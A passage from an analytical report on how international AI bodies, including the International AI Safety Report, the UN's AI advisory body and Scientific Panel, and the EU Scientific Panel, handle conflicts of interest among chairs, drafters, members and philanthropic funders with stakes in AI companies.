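The gap matters most for the Chair and the lead writers. A full IPCC procedure, with a committee and appeals, would be excessive for someone who drafts four pages in a fortnight, but asking that person to fill in a short form would be reasonable. The case for checking Bengio's interests is much stronger, because as Chair he has the final say.

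### Whether other safeguards can replace declarations

The organisers can point to several protections that do not depend on knowing anyone's interests, the most substantial being the Expert Advisory Panel. Bengio and colleagues list nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU on the 2026 panel. A group this varied is likely to notice a chapter that plainly favours one company or country. The 2026 panel had no nominee from the United States, home of most leading AI developers, although the 2025 panel did.

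The panel has already changed the text. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’*, Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, says that Ireland objected to the treatment of human rights in early drafts and that "the team in the UK" dealt with this in later versions. But panel members can only respond to what a draft contains. If a writer with shares in an AI developer leaves out an unflattering study, a member who does not know about the shares has no particular reason to look for it. Panel members also do not have to declare their own interests.

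Citations help readers check what the writers included more than what they left out. The Safety Report goes further than most reports by marking company research in its citations. In the interim report and the 2025 updates, an asterisk marks every reference that an AI company published and every preprint with at least half its authors at such a company. Readers can quickly see how much a paragraph relies on company research.

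The asterisk also misses some company research, because the test of authors' affiliations applies only to preprints. The interim report cites the paper on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins, without an asterisk. Most of its authors worked at Google DeepMind or its sister company Isomorphic Labs, but it appeared in *Nature*. Still, the organisers plainly considered how a company tie might affect a source. They promised transparency about sources and contributors in the same sentence, but built a system only for sources.

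The Chair's discretion over the content protects the writers from outside pressure, including from governments and companies. Bengio wrote in the 2025 edition that it was important to him that the UK agreed to the writers' "complete independence". That discretion does not address interests that the Chair or a writer already has. Concentrating authority in one person makes that person's interests matter more, which is why the WHO does not let anyone with a financial conflict chair a guideline group.

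A company could gain from a sentence in the Safety Report, though less than from one in the Code. Ministers use the report as evidence, and a finding that outsiders can easily remove the safeguards from openly released models could help a company that keeps its models closed. The organisers can also argue that nobody gains much from a text that recommends no policies, but the IPCC does not recommend policies either, and it still requires declarations from its authors.

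These safeguards make a badly slanted report unlikely. But they work by catching errors in the text, and none of them identifies which parts a reader or reviewer should check most carefully.

### Claims of independence and their critics

The UK government's web page introducing the 2025 edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, states that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". Taken literally, this is wrong, because Ireland's objections changed the text, and the same page calls industry leaders' comments valuable and says that the writers used feedback where needed. The government probably meant that no company or ministry could dictate the wording, which fits the procedures.

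The word "independent" causes a similar problem in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. The release credits the report to more than 100 independent experts, but only about a third of them wrote it. The total also appears to include panel members who work for the governments that nominated them, such as Johnson at DSIT. They may give their honest opinion, but they are not independent of government in the ordinary sense.

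Critics have focused more on the report's organisation and tone than on anyone's finances. In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, published an assessment by a large group of researchers. They credited the report with accomplishing "a great deal in a short time", but thought it was limited in its inclusiveness and independence and lacked a permanent home. Carnegie has since reviewed both full editions, and one of its staff, Scott Singer, helped write the second.

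Seoighe objected that the interim report's tone was "excessively negative" and could leave the impression that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. His objection appears in an appendix to the report, as the procedures allow. He was complaining about bias rather than a conflict of interest, and the usual remedy for bias is a balanced team. The Safety Report's team is fairly balanced. Its contributors include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers known for their scepticism about AI catastrophe, although Bengio, who has the final say, is among the best-known people warning of it.

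Bengio also publicly argues for particular policies. In an interview about the 2026 edition, he said it was in countries' "rational interest" to reach an international agreement on AI. Transformer's piece *Yoshua Bengio* notes that he was speaking as a researcher, not as Chair. That keeps his opinion out of the report's official findings, but he still decides their wording.

No published criticism of the lack of declarations has turned up, and neither has any explanation from Bengio or the writers of how they meant to apply the principle on contributors' interests.

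## Checking the UN's advisory bodies on AI

The UN gave company executives seats on its first advisory body on AI without publishing any rule on members' interests. Governments agreed that members of the UN Panel must disclose conflicts of interest, but did not decide who would read the disclosures or whether the public could see them.

### The High-level Advisory Body of 2023–24

The United Nations invited nominations of experts from industry as well as from governments, universities and civil society in its call for members, *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It promised to judge nominees on their suitability, capacity and willingness to contribute. The call does not mention nominees' interests, though the nomination form may have asked about them.

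The United Nations printed the terms of reference at the back of the body's final report. They take up one page and have no clause on interests either. They include an instruction to respect "industry prerogatives in the governance of artificial intelligence", with no explanation of what these are.

Under the terms of reference, members serve in a personal capacity, but all stakeholder groups "will be represented" in the body's Executive Committee. Members cannot easily do both. An industry executive who speaks only for herself has a potential conflict of interest that she would not have if she openly represented industry.

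The UN responded to this problem by stating that members served in a "personal capacity". The final report adds that its wording does not imply endorsement by the members' organisations. This makes clear that Microsoft, for example, had not agreed to the recommendations, but it does not show whether a member's job at Microsoft had influenced the recommendations.

James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, was one of the two co-chairs. His job would have ruled him out as chair under the WHO's rules for guideline groups.

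Companies had a stake in the body's work. Its terms of reference asked it to consider a new international agency for AI, and its final report describes powers the agency might have, including investigating misuse and verifying compliance. The members decided not to recommend an agency for now, citing the practical difficulty of building large international institutions. Nothing suggests that the executives decisively influenced that decision, but the UN did not publish whether any member had declared an interest in it or stepped aside.

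The final report's member list leaves out employers. A reader has to look elsewhere to learn that Manyika works for Google, or that Jaan Tallinn funds AI safety work and invests in AI companies. No published objection to the executives' seats has turned up, perhaps because the UN had openly invited industry to take part.

The UN paid more attention to where the body's money came from. The United Nations' *Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a project document for a UN trust fund, sets a budget of US$357,581 for the year from November 2023. Most of this was for travel, but up to US$63,317 was for help with drafting the interim report, including from consultants. The document lists ten risks to the project. The only one it rates "very high" is that the UN might accept money from sources "not aligned with UN values". To prevent this, the fund's managers were to vet unfamiliar donors.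 None of the ten risks concerns the interests of the members or the consultants. Donors got places on a project advisory group, which was to meet quarterly and give "strategic and technical advice".

### How governments rewrote the disclosure clause

Governments negotiated the UN Panel's founding resolution in 2025, and its clause on conflicts of interest changed between drafts. A June draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, encouraged candidates to disclose all "actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest". The United Nations issued a new draft on 24 June that required disclosure but dropped the three adjectives. The 17 July draft left the clause unchanged. The final text is the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as Resolution 79/325.

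| Text | Disclosure | What candidates disclose | Donations to the Panel | Most members allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft of June 2025 | Encouraged | Actual, potential and perceived conflicts | Publication not mentioned | No limit |
| Draft of 24 June | Required | Conflicts | Made public | Two per nationality |
| Draft of 17 July | Required | Conflicts | Made public | Two per affiliation |
| Resolution of 26 August | Required | Conflicts | Made public | Two per nationality or affiliation |

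The change from "encourages" to "requires" means a candidate who conceals a known conflict now breaks a rule, although the resolution sets no penalty. All four versions ask for disclosure at nomination and "on an ongoing basis" after appointment.

Dropping the adjectives made it less clear what candidates must disclose. A professor whose laboratory receives US$300,000 a year from Microsoft might be sure that the money does not affect her. Under the first June draft, she would have had reason to mention the grant anyway, because other people could perceive a conflict. Under the resolution, she could decide that she has no conflict and therefore nothing to disclose.

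Under the resolution, conflicts could include interests that "may affect impartiality or independence", so a cautious candidate would list the grant. But she still has to decide for herself whether she has a conflict, as bidders for the support work on the Code did.

The drafts include no reason for removing the adjectives. Negotiators may have thought it unfair to make people disclose what someone else might perceive. However, the EU had already required this in the rule for its Scientific Panel.

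The resolution does not name a reviewer, set a look-back period or mention family members. It also does not require the UN to publish the disclosures, although it says donations to the Panel are to be made public "in the interest of full transparency".

The limit of two members per affiliation prevents any one employer from dominating the Panel. Princeton University and ETH Zurich have two members each, while Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft have one each. The limit applies to universities and AI developers alike, so it does little to control how many members work in the industry.

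Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke (2026) writes that governments widely agreed the Panel needed protection from large technology companies but disagreed about their own role. Developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted what Oweke calls a "vague resolution".

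As a result, the Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write its rules of procedure, including any policy on conflicts of interest. At the IPCC, member governments adopted the equivalent rules. The Panel's approach keeps governments out of the rule-making, but the co-chairs and vice-chairs will be subject to the policy they write.

### A recusal rule from 2002

The resolution does not mention recusal, but the UN's older *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002) do. They apply to everyone with the legal status of "experts on mission", which the UN gives to people who carry out tasks for it without being staff. Members of the UN Panel have this status.

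These regulations forbid an expert to help manage a business, or hold a financial interest in one, if the expert or the business could benefit because of the expert's UN position. An expert with such a conflict must give up the financial interest or formally withdraw from the matter. A member who owned shares in a company that sells AI to hospitals would have to sell the shares or withdraw from work on any passage about medical AI that could benefit the company.

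According to the official commentary on the regulations, most experts on mission work part-time for the UN and have other jobs, which is allowed as long as those jobs are compatible with their UN role. The recusal rule might not apply to a Google DeepMind researcher who has no shares and no part in running the company. But large technology companies often pay their researchers partly in shares, in which case the rule could apply.

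The regulations are much weaker on uncovering such interests. Experts must file a financial disclosure statement only if the Secretary-General asks for one, and the statement stays confidential. The Secretary-General decides whether there is a conflict after consulting whoever appointed the expert (the General Assembly, for the UN Panel). It is not publicly known whether the Secretary-General has asked any of the 40 members for a statement, or whether any member has withdrawn from a discussion.

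Another provision bars experts from accepting pay from any outside source for their official functions. Panel members serve unpaid, and they held more than 60 online meetings and a three-day in-person meeting in about three months. Some presumably attended during working hours while their university or company paid their normal salary. The regulations do not specify whether that salary counts as outside pay.

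The regulations also allow experts their personal convictions, but require them to keep those convictions from harming their work and to avoid public statements that reflect badly on their impartiality. At the launch of the Panel's first report, Yoshua Bengio said that he and his co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, were active in policy discussions outside the UN, according to an automatic UN transcript. Under the commentary, the UN decides when such activity goes too far.

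### From 2,600 applications to 40 members

The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* (2025) asked candidates to complete an online form and email a CV of up to three pages between 25 September and 31 October 2025. The selection criteria on that page are expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders. They do not include interests. Since the resolution made disclosure part of the nomination, the form was the natural place for it. The UN put an overview of the form's questions online, and checking those questions is the first step in judging the members' disclosures.

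The United Nations says that "all candidates were assessed" on merit, but does not say who assessed them. In its *Call for applications for the Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Portugal's science funding agency, FCT, attributed the call to three UN bodies: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Staff at these bodies may also have reviewed the applications, but the UN has not confirmed this.

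Secretary-General António Guterres submitted the list of 40 names on 4 February 2026, just over three months after applications closed. The reviewers could hardly have examined every applicant's interests in that time, but they could have examined those of a shortlist.

Guterres described the members as independent of any government, company or institution (CGTN, 2026). This cannot mean that they have no ties to companies, since Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large US technology company. Three work for Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and the fourth is evidently Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce.

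That count leaves out members who founded companies. According to their United Nations biographies, Román Orús is co-founder and chief scientific officer of Multiverse Computing, Tuka Alhanai is a founding partner of Ghamut, an AI services firm, and Vukosi Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs a research laboratory. The biographies do not show which of these founders still own shares. A founder with a large stake could have more to gain from a favourable passage than a salaried researcher at Google.

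No declaration from any of the 40 members has turned up in public, nor has a conflict-of-interest committee or a set of rules of procedure. The resolution required the members to file declarations, so they may all have done so, and someone at the UN may have reviewed the filings carefully.

On the day of the announcement, a UN official said that the Panel would talk to private research laboratories under safeguards against conflicts of interest, according to Citizen Portal's *UN Secretary‑General submits 40 nominees for independent scientific AI panel* (2026). That article is a machine-written summary of the press conference, so the official's exact words may have been different. The official apparently said that the resolution required these safeguards, but the resolution requires only disclosure.

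### Ties to governments

The General Assembly appointed the members on 12 February, eight days after Guterres submitted the list. Unlike the WHO, the UN did not ask the public to comment on the names first.

Ukraine's representative relied on "available information" when objecting to Andrei Neznamov, the Russian nominee from the state-owned bank Sberbank, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), a report from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe. This wording suggests, but does not prove, that Ukraine had not seen a declaration from Neznamov.

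The Assembly had no committee to refer the objection to. It voted on the 40 names together, and held a vote only because the United States requested one. The United States objected to the Panel itself, which its representative called a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The 117 countries that voted in favour were therefore choosing whether to have a Panel, so their votes are poor evidence that they had considered Neznamov's ties and found them acceptable. He remains a member, and no UN response to Ukraine has been found.

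Experts on mission must promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government. This addresses only part of Ukraine's concern, because an employee of a state-owned bank can often guess what the state would like without being told. A rule that covered such dependence would also have to apply to people from friendlier countries. Yutaka Matsuo, the Japanese member, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Japan helps to fund the Panel. Neznamov chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. Governments often consult leading scientists, so excluding everyone with such a role would be a mistake, but members should declare these roles.

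Governments could also influence who applied. Ferhat Abbas University in Sétif, Algeria, told its researchers to submit their files for a "national validation step" ten days before they applied to the UN. The UN's call had no such step. If a government can block an application, the candidates it lets through may be indebted to it, and the UN would have to ask about this on its form to find out.

### The preliminary report and its donors

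The Panel published its first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on 1 July 2026. The report lists the members by name and country without their employers, while the Safety Report gives its writers' affiliations. A minister who reads only the preliminary report would not learn that Joëlle Barral, listed under France, leads AI research at Google DeepMind.

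The report's executive summary gives AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as its first example of AI's benefits to science. The bibliography includes a post about GigaChat, a language model from Sberbank's technology business, among sources on models from many other countries and companies. AlphaFold is an obvious example to choose, and one citation gives Sberbank little advantage. There is no sign that Barral or Neznamov was involved in either choice, but readers cannot rule it out because the report does not record who drafted which passage or who stepped aside.

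A short statement on the Panel's scientific independence bases that independence on the members' status as experts on mission and their promise not to take instructions. It mentions that the 2002 regulations cover conduct but does not explain the recusal rule. It also omits the duty to disclose conflicts of interest, even though the UN's website presents that duty as a main safeguard of the Panel's impartiality.

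The last page has a note of thanks to four donors for "financial and in-kind contributions": the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy funded by Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. The note does not include the amounts, any conditions, or which donors gave money and which gave help in kind. Spain had offered to host the Panel's first in-person meeting, so some of its contribution may have been in kind.

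Publishing the names arguably satisfies the resolution, which requires only that contributions be made public. But readers cannot tell from the names whether the Omidyar Network Fund paid for a few plane tickets or for most of the Panel's work, which affects how much influence it could have had. The UN can publish a budget to the nearest dollar, as it did in the trust fund's document for the earlier Advisory Body.

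All three donor countries have nationals on the Panel, but so do 34 other countries, so this is weak evidence of favouritism. Spain played a larger part than the other two donors because it also co-led the negotiations on the founding resolution with Costa Rica.

The report gives more detail about its staff. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting. According to a footnote, they report to the Panel on content and to the university only on administrative matters, which prevents the UN's digital office from controlling the text through its staff. Nine rapporteurs came from other UN bodies, including UNESCO and the UN human rights office. The UN also states that the Panel's findings are not subject to its review or approval.

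The resolution's disclosure clause covers only the Panel's members, not these staff or outside experts whom the Panel consults informally. Mila, Bengio's institute, says several members of its community contributed to the report. The report does not list outside contributors, so readers cannot identify these people or their roles.

### The criticism from Umeå

A week after publication, five researchers at the AI Policy Lab of Umeå University in Sweden argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel had not shown it was independent (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that "naming donors is not the same as managing their influence" and that the report should have included the amounts and conditions of the donations, as well as declarations from individual members. They also wrote that the omissions were "not evidence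 of capture" and that they did not doubt the integrity of the Panel's prominent members.

They also found it awkward that three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth funded a report warning about the concentration of AI power in rich countries and companies. This is a fair point about appearances, but it would be stronger if the donors stood to gain from particular findings, which nobody can judge without knowing the conditions of the grants.

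Their criticism of the Panel's evidence is more specific. In its report, the Panel warns that AI developers often assess the safety of their own systems, but it relies heavily on developers' figures to describe what AI can do. Some of this is unavoidable, because the companies have the best access to their models. The Panel could still have marked company research in its references, as the Safety Report did with asterisks.

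Tucker and colleagues suspect that the members' own research agendas led the Panel to emphasise advanced models and catastrophic risk over the harms of existing systems. That would be a bias rather than a conflict of interest, and the claim is debatable, because the executive summary also discusses deepfake sexual violence, mental health, job losses and languages that AI serves badly. The Panel does not explain how it chose or ranked its topics, so readers have no good way to settle the question.

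The researchers also object that the report presents a consensus among 40 experts, even though its mandate includes documenting disagreement. The Panel's own descriptions of that consensus are inconsistent. Ressa told journalists that the report was "the minimum we all agree on", but its disclaimer says that no member has to endorse every point.

The critics overlook existing rules on two matters. The resolution's disclosure clause and the 2002 regulations partly address the Panel's independence from industry and from states, but the critics write that neither the report nor the documents on the Panel's organisation address it. According to the report, the Panel had full discretion over its content, and Bengio said at the launch that the Panel had deliberately separated science from policy to avoid the IPCC's difficulties. The critics, however, find it unclear whether governments can filter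 the Panel's text, as they do with the IPCC's summaries. They are right that none of this lets an outsider check a member's interests. Their proposed remedies include published declarations and a standing committee.

The article ends with a short disclosure of the kind that the critics want from the Panel. Virginia Dignum had been a member of the High-level Advisory Body, which recommended creating the Panel. The lab has grants from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation, a Swedish funder. The editor added that Tech Policy Press, which published the article, had received money from the Omidyar Network. The disclosure leaves out that the lab had advised the UN on the Panel's design during a public consultation (AI Policy Lab, 2025). Having given this advice could make the researchers more critical of a Panel that did not follow it, though it is not a financial interest.

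The United Kingdom had made a similar request before the Panel began work. When the members were appointed in February, its representative urged them to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. Neither a document setting out such procedures nor a reply from the Panel to Tucker and colleagues has turned up. The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

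## Judging ties to philanthropic funders

The Omidyar Network Fund supported the UN Panel directly, but philanthropic money more often reaches an international AI text through the people who write it. A funder gives a grant to a non-profit or university group, which pays the salary of a researcher who spends some working hours on the text. The researcher may never speak to the funder, and readers usually see only the employer's name.

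### How a grant reaches a drafter

Markus Anderljung worked at GovAI, a British research institute, while he was a vice-chair of the Code. The role was unpaid, so GovAI presumably paid for his time. In October 2024, a month after the Commission named him, Open Philanthropy (2024) recommended a grant of US$2.5 million to GovAI. A November record from Open Philanthropy (2024) lists another US$400,000 over two years. Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles funders' records, lists two more grants totalling US$2,995,207 on its page *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)*. These grants total about US$5.9 million in five months, all while the Code was being drafted.

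The grants were for general support, so GovAI could decide how to spend them. Nothing in the records links the grants to the Code. But GovAI's annual report for 2024 lists the Code and the Safety Report among the initiatives that drew on its researchers' work, and a funder deciding whether to renew a grant would want to know that.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its biggest funder is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who gives with his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Three other funders matter in this field:

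- Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gives directly and through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants.
- Schmidt Sciences is the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife, Wendy.
- The Future of Life Institute makes grants and also campaigns on AI policy.

These funders differ greatly in size. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, publishes the dates and amounts of the grants it receives. It lists nine from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, totaling about US$47.8 million. The latest, in October 2026, was for US$22.7 million, about 50 times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in the same month. Tallinn gave US$600,000 in January 2025.

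The same page records a US$100,000 donation in December 2025 from a Girish Sastry, apparently the writer listed as "Independent" in the 2026 Safety Report. Readers could reasonably want to know when a writer helps fund an organisation whose work the report might cite, although donating to a research institute is not a conflict of interest.

### What readers can learn about six employers

| Employer | Link to the texts | Known funding | Where readers can find it |
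|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Anderljung, vice-chair of the Code | Open Philanthropy, about US$5.9 million from October 2024 to February 2025 | Funder's grant records and a compilation of them |
| Epoch AI | Anson Ho, Safety Report writer | Coefficient Giving, about US$47.8 million since 2022 | Itemised on its own website |
| METR | Hjalmar Wijk, who has worked there, is on the EU Scientific Panel | The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the UK's AI Security Institute and others; no amounts | Its own website |
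| LawZero | Bengio, Chair of the Safety Report | Future of Life Institute, Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences; UK government, up to £697,756 | Press coverage and a parliamentary answer |
| KIRA Center | Daniel Privitera, vice-chair of the Code | None found | – |
| SaferAI | Safety Report writer | None found | – |

"None found" is no evidence that KIRA or SaferAI conceals anything. They may answer anyone who asks.

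The international texts do not fill these gaps. The Safety Report lists the writers' employers but not who funds them, and the Commission announced only the names and roles of the Code's chairs. The United Nations' page about the UN Panel introduces Bengio as co-president of LawZero but does not mention LawZero's donors. This omission is substantial, because press coverage of LawZero's launch in June 2025 put its initial funding at about US$30 million.

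METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, shows why a list of donors may not be enough. METR names its main supporters and says it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In an earlier online post, its founder Elizabeth Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from some of those employees, though not from senior decision-makers, and only if the donations made up less than half its funding. She also wrote that AI developers gave METR free access to their models, in some cases for research unrelated to a particular evaluation. A rule on interests should cover such access even though no money changes hands, as the IPCC's form does by including non-financial support such as equipment and facilities.

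### Grants on the EU Scientific Panel's forms

The best place to look for a drafter's or adviser's grants is the form that the European Commission gave applicants to the EU Scientific Panel. In the Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), applicants had to list any support that they or their "research entity" had received within the past five years from an organisation with an interest in the panel's field, which the form defines to include non-profits and governments. The regulation behind the form sets no such period. For each grant, applicants had to give the dates, the funder's name and a description, but not the amount.

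The wording covers an employer's grants even if the applicant never handled them, so Anderljung, now a panel member, should have listed Open Philanthropy's grants to GovAI if he still belonged to it when he applied. Bengio had to update his form before his appointment in June 2026, so it should include a UK government grant to LawZero that was public by February.

The Commission publishes all 60 members' declarations in a single PDF, but it told applicants it would ask search engines to leave their forms out of search results. A web search therefore turns up none of the grants that members declared. To find out who funds a member, readers have to go to the Commission's own page and look up the member's name in the PDF. The Commission also promised to keep each form online only while the expert is a member, so anyone who may need to judge the panel's advice later should save a copy now.

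Publishing quickly also matters. The Future of Life Institute, which funds AI safety work, asked the Commission to publish the declarations within two weeks, but the final regulation sets no deadline.

### Funders who own shares in AI developers

Several research funders in this field also invested in an AI company, so unlike most research funders, they gain when one does well. When Anthropic announced its first funding round in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others.

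Coacci (2025) writes in a Fortune profile, *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, that Moskovitz and Tuna moved a US$500 million stake in Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle, which will reinvest the returns. No statement by the couple on the terms has turned up. If the report is right, they will not get richer when Anthropic's shares rise, but the vehicle may have more money to give away, which could benefit organisations that employ drafters. That is a much weaker incentive than owning the shares, and it is easy to overlook.

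No similar transfer by Tallinn has been found, nor any statement of what he still owns. His holdings in 2026 are therefore unknown, and a drafter whose employer depends on his funding would have to ask about them.

Funders can also have ties to developers without holding shares, through gifts, board seats, jobs or marriage. Moskovitz and Tuna gave US$30 million to OpenAI's non-profit arm in 2017, according to Coacci. Fortune (2025) reports that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy with them, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

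Anthropic's flotation on 19 November 2026 made such holdings easier to value and sell, and also made them worth more. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the company was worth roughly US$1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated these pledges at US$37.8 billion when the company was worth US$380 billion. That was nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had donated in its history. At the first-day value, the same stakes would make the pledges worth about US$174 billion, less any dilution from new shares.

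Funders may donate shares instead of cash. According to UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress' Ire*, founders who donate shares can deduct their full market value and avoid the tax they would have owed on selling them. That gives founders a strong reason to donate shares rather than sell them and donate the cash. An institute or any other drafter's employer that accepted Anthropic shares would have a direct financial interest in Anthropic until it sold them. It could resolve this by selling the shares as soon as it received them.

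A large donation from Anthropic employees would not solve the funding problem for organisations that have to be independent of Anthropic. The company's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the kinds of non-profits that might do the reviewing. METR refuses such donations. When Transformer checked in early 2026, three other non-profits in the field, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI, had no published policy on them.

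### Bias or conflict of interest?

People who regard grants as harmless can point out that a grant pays the same salary whatever the text concludes. A researcher at GovAI does not get a bonus if the Code requires more testing. Funders also tend to choose people who already share their concerns, so a drafter who worries about AI catastrophe probably did so before the grant. On this view the drafter has a bias rather than a conflict of interest, and the organisers should balance the team with people who think differently. Treating every grant as a conflict would also exclude a large share of the experts outside companies, many of whom would have no other funding.

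Critics reply that drafters' careers can depend on a funder even if no single sentence they write earns anyone money. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) traces how the same billionaires invest in AI companies and fund the charities behind supposedly independent evaluators, and how staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the charities had been set up with oil money. He expects defenders to mention donated shares and replies that the structure matters more than any individual's intentions.

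The oil comparison is a good test of how a funding tie looks, but it makes the funders sound more alike than they are. A donor who has kept their shares has more to gain than one who has given them all away or never had any. Bak-Coleman also writes about evaluators, who judge particular companies' models. A drafter of the Safety Report summarises research on the whole field, so a funder has fewer ways to benefit.

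His point about dependence is better supported. Coefficient Giving has conceded that it holds "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding", and has urged other donors to correct its blind spots. Epoch AI's accounts are consistent with this. Organisations that rely on one source can lose their funding suddenly. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had put US$500 million into Anthropic, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also backed work on AI risk. When FTX collapsed in 2022, non-profits that were counting on grants from its charitable fund suddenly had to do without them.

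None of this shows that a funder has influenced an international text, and no example of a funder asking for a change has turned up. Critics also disagree about whom the money helps. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. Others think the money gives advocates of regulation too much influence. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* mentions a 2023 Politico report on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" and which funded fellows working on AI in Senate Democratic offices. Both complaints could be true of different grants, but neither is evidence about a particular drafter.

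Balancing a team is a good remedy for bias, but organisers need to know about members' grants to do it. Suppose a working group has one member each from GovAI, Epoch AI and LawZero. The group looks varied because these are separate organisations in different countries, but it is less varied than it looks if one funder pays a large part of all three budgets. The organisers might still want all three people, and could add someone whose career does not depend on that funder.

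The argument reached the UN Panel in September 2026, when Byline Times (2026) reported on the Panel's ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, but that word does not establish how serious the ties were. In November, Kahl (2026) wrote in *One Expert, Many Seats* that the UN had assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and had agreed on remedies, including recusal, where necessary. If so, the UN handled members' interests more carefully than the Panel's founding resolution required. Outsiders still cannot see which members recused themselves, or from what.

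### Testing a grant against the IPCC and EU forms

Suppose a researcher, Ana, works at a non-profit that gets 70 per cent of its income from one foundation. The foundation's founder owns US$200 million of Anthropic shares. Ana is drafting a passage on whether developers should have to publish the results of their safety tests.

The IPCC's form would require Ana to declare more than the grant. The IPCC tells authors to declare the relevant interests of people and organisations with whom they have contracts or substantial common interests, if others could see these as an undue influence, and its examples include "sponsoring or funding entities". Ana should therefore declare the founder's shares if she knows about them. If her colleagues could lose their jobs over a passage that annoyed the foundation, she should also answer yes to the form's question about harm to colleagues.

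The IPCC might still decide that Ana has no conflict of interest, because she would not gain personally from the passage. A reviewer applying the policy's broader definition could find a conflict if the foundation's money could significantly impair her objectivity, or if the passage could give Anthropic or the founder an unfair advantage. The policy's wording supports either conclusion, but it clearly does not support leaving the grant off the form.

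The EU form gives the critics more support. The European Commission counts an interest as a conflict if people could reasonably perceive it as compromising an expert's independence, even if nobody stands to gain. Ana's dependence on one foundation could therefore count, even if its founder owned no shares. She must declare the grant, but the form has no question about what her funder owns. She might add the shares under "other relevant information", but if she did not, the Commission would have to find out about them itself.

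The EU form is better at revealing a grant to an employer, because it goes back five years and expressly includes the research entity, while the IPCC's guidance is better at revealing the funder's own stake.

Ana would not necessarily lose her place if she declared the grant. The Commission can appoint an expert with restrictions, such as barring them from drafting certain opinions or from discussing and voting on some agenda items. This partly makes up for the regulation's lack of a duty to abstain from votes on qualified alerts. However, the Commission has to decide on restrictions for each member, so they work only if somebody notices the tie.

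A test that METR uses for its own risk assessments would also work here. As Bak-Coleman quotes it, staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether publishing them would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment". Ana's grant would probably pass this test for most of a general report. A reader who learned that a foundation paid her employer would have little reason to distrust her summary of research on deepfakes.

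The answer changes if the passage could affect her employer's income or the value of her funder's shares. Suppose that Ana's non-profit tests AI models for a fee, and the working group is deciding whether developers must hire outside testers. That requirement would bring her employer business, whatever the foundation thinks, and Ana's job may depend on it. This is a conflict of interest even on a narrow reading. She could explain how testing works and then leave the decision to others. Likewise, she should stay out of a decision about a particular Anthropic model while her main funder has US$200 million invested in the company.

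For everything else, her grant is best treated as a potential conflict of interest. It belongs on the form and in a public summary, but she can keep drafting. Calling it a bias and not declaring it would leave the organisers without the information they need to balance the team.

### Grants from companies and governments

The same questions apply to a company's grant, but the answers are usually more worrying because an AI developer has a direct stake in the text. If Microsoft gave a professor's laboratory US$300,000, the funder would be a company that could gain from a weaker testing requirement in the Code. A foundation that gave the same amount but had no investments in AI could not gain in the same way.

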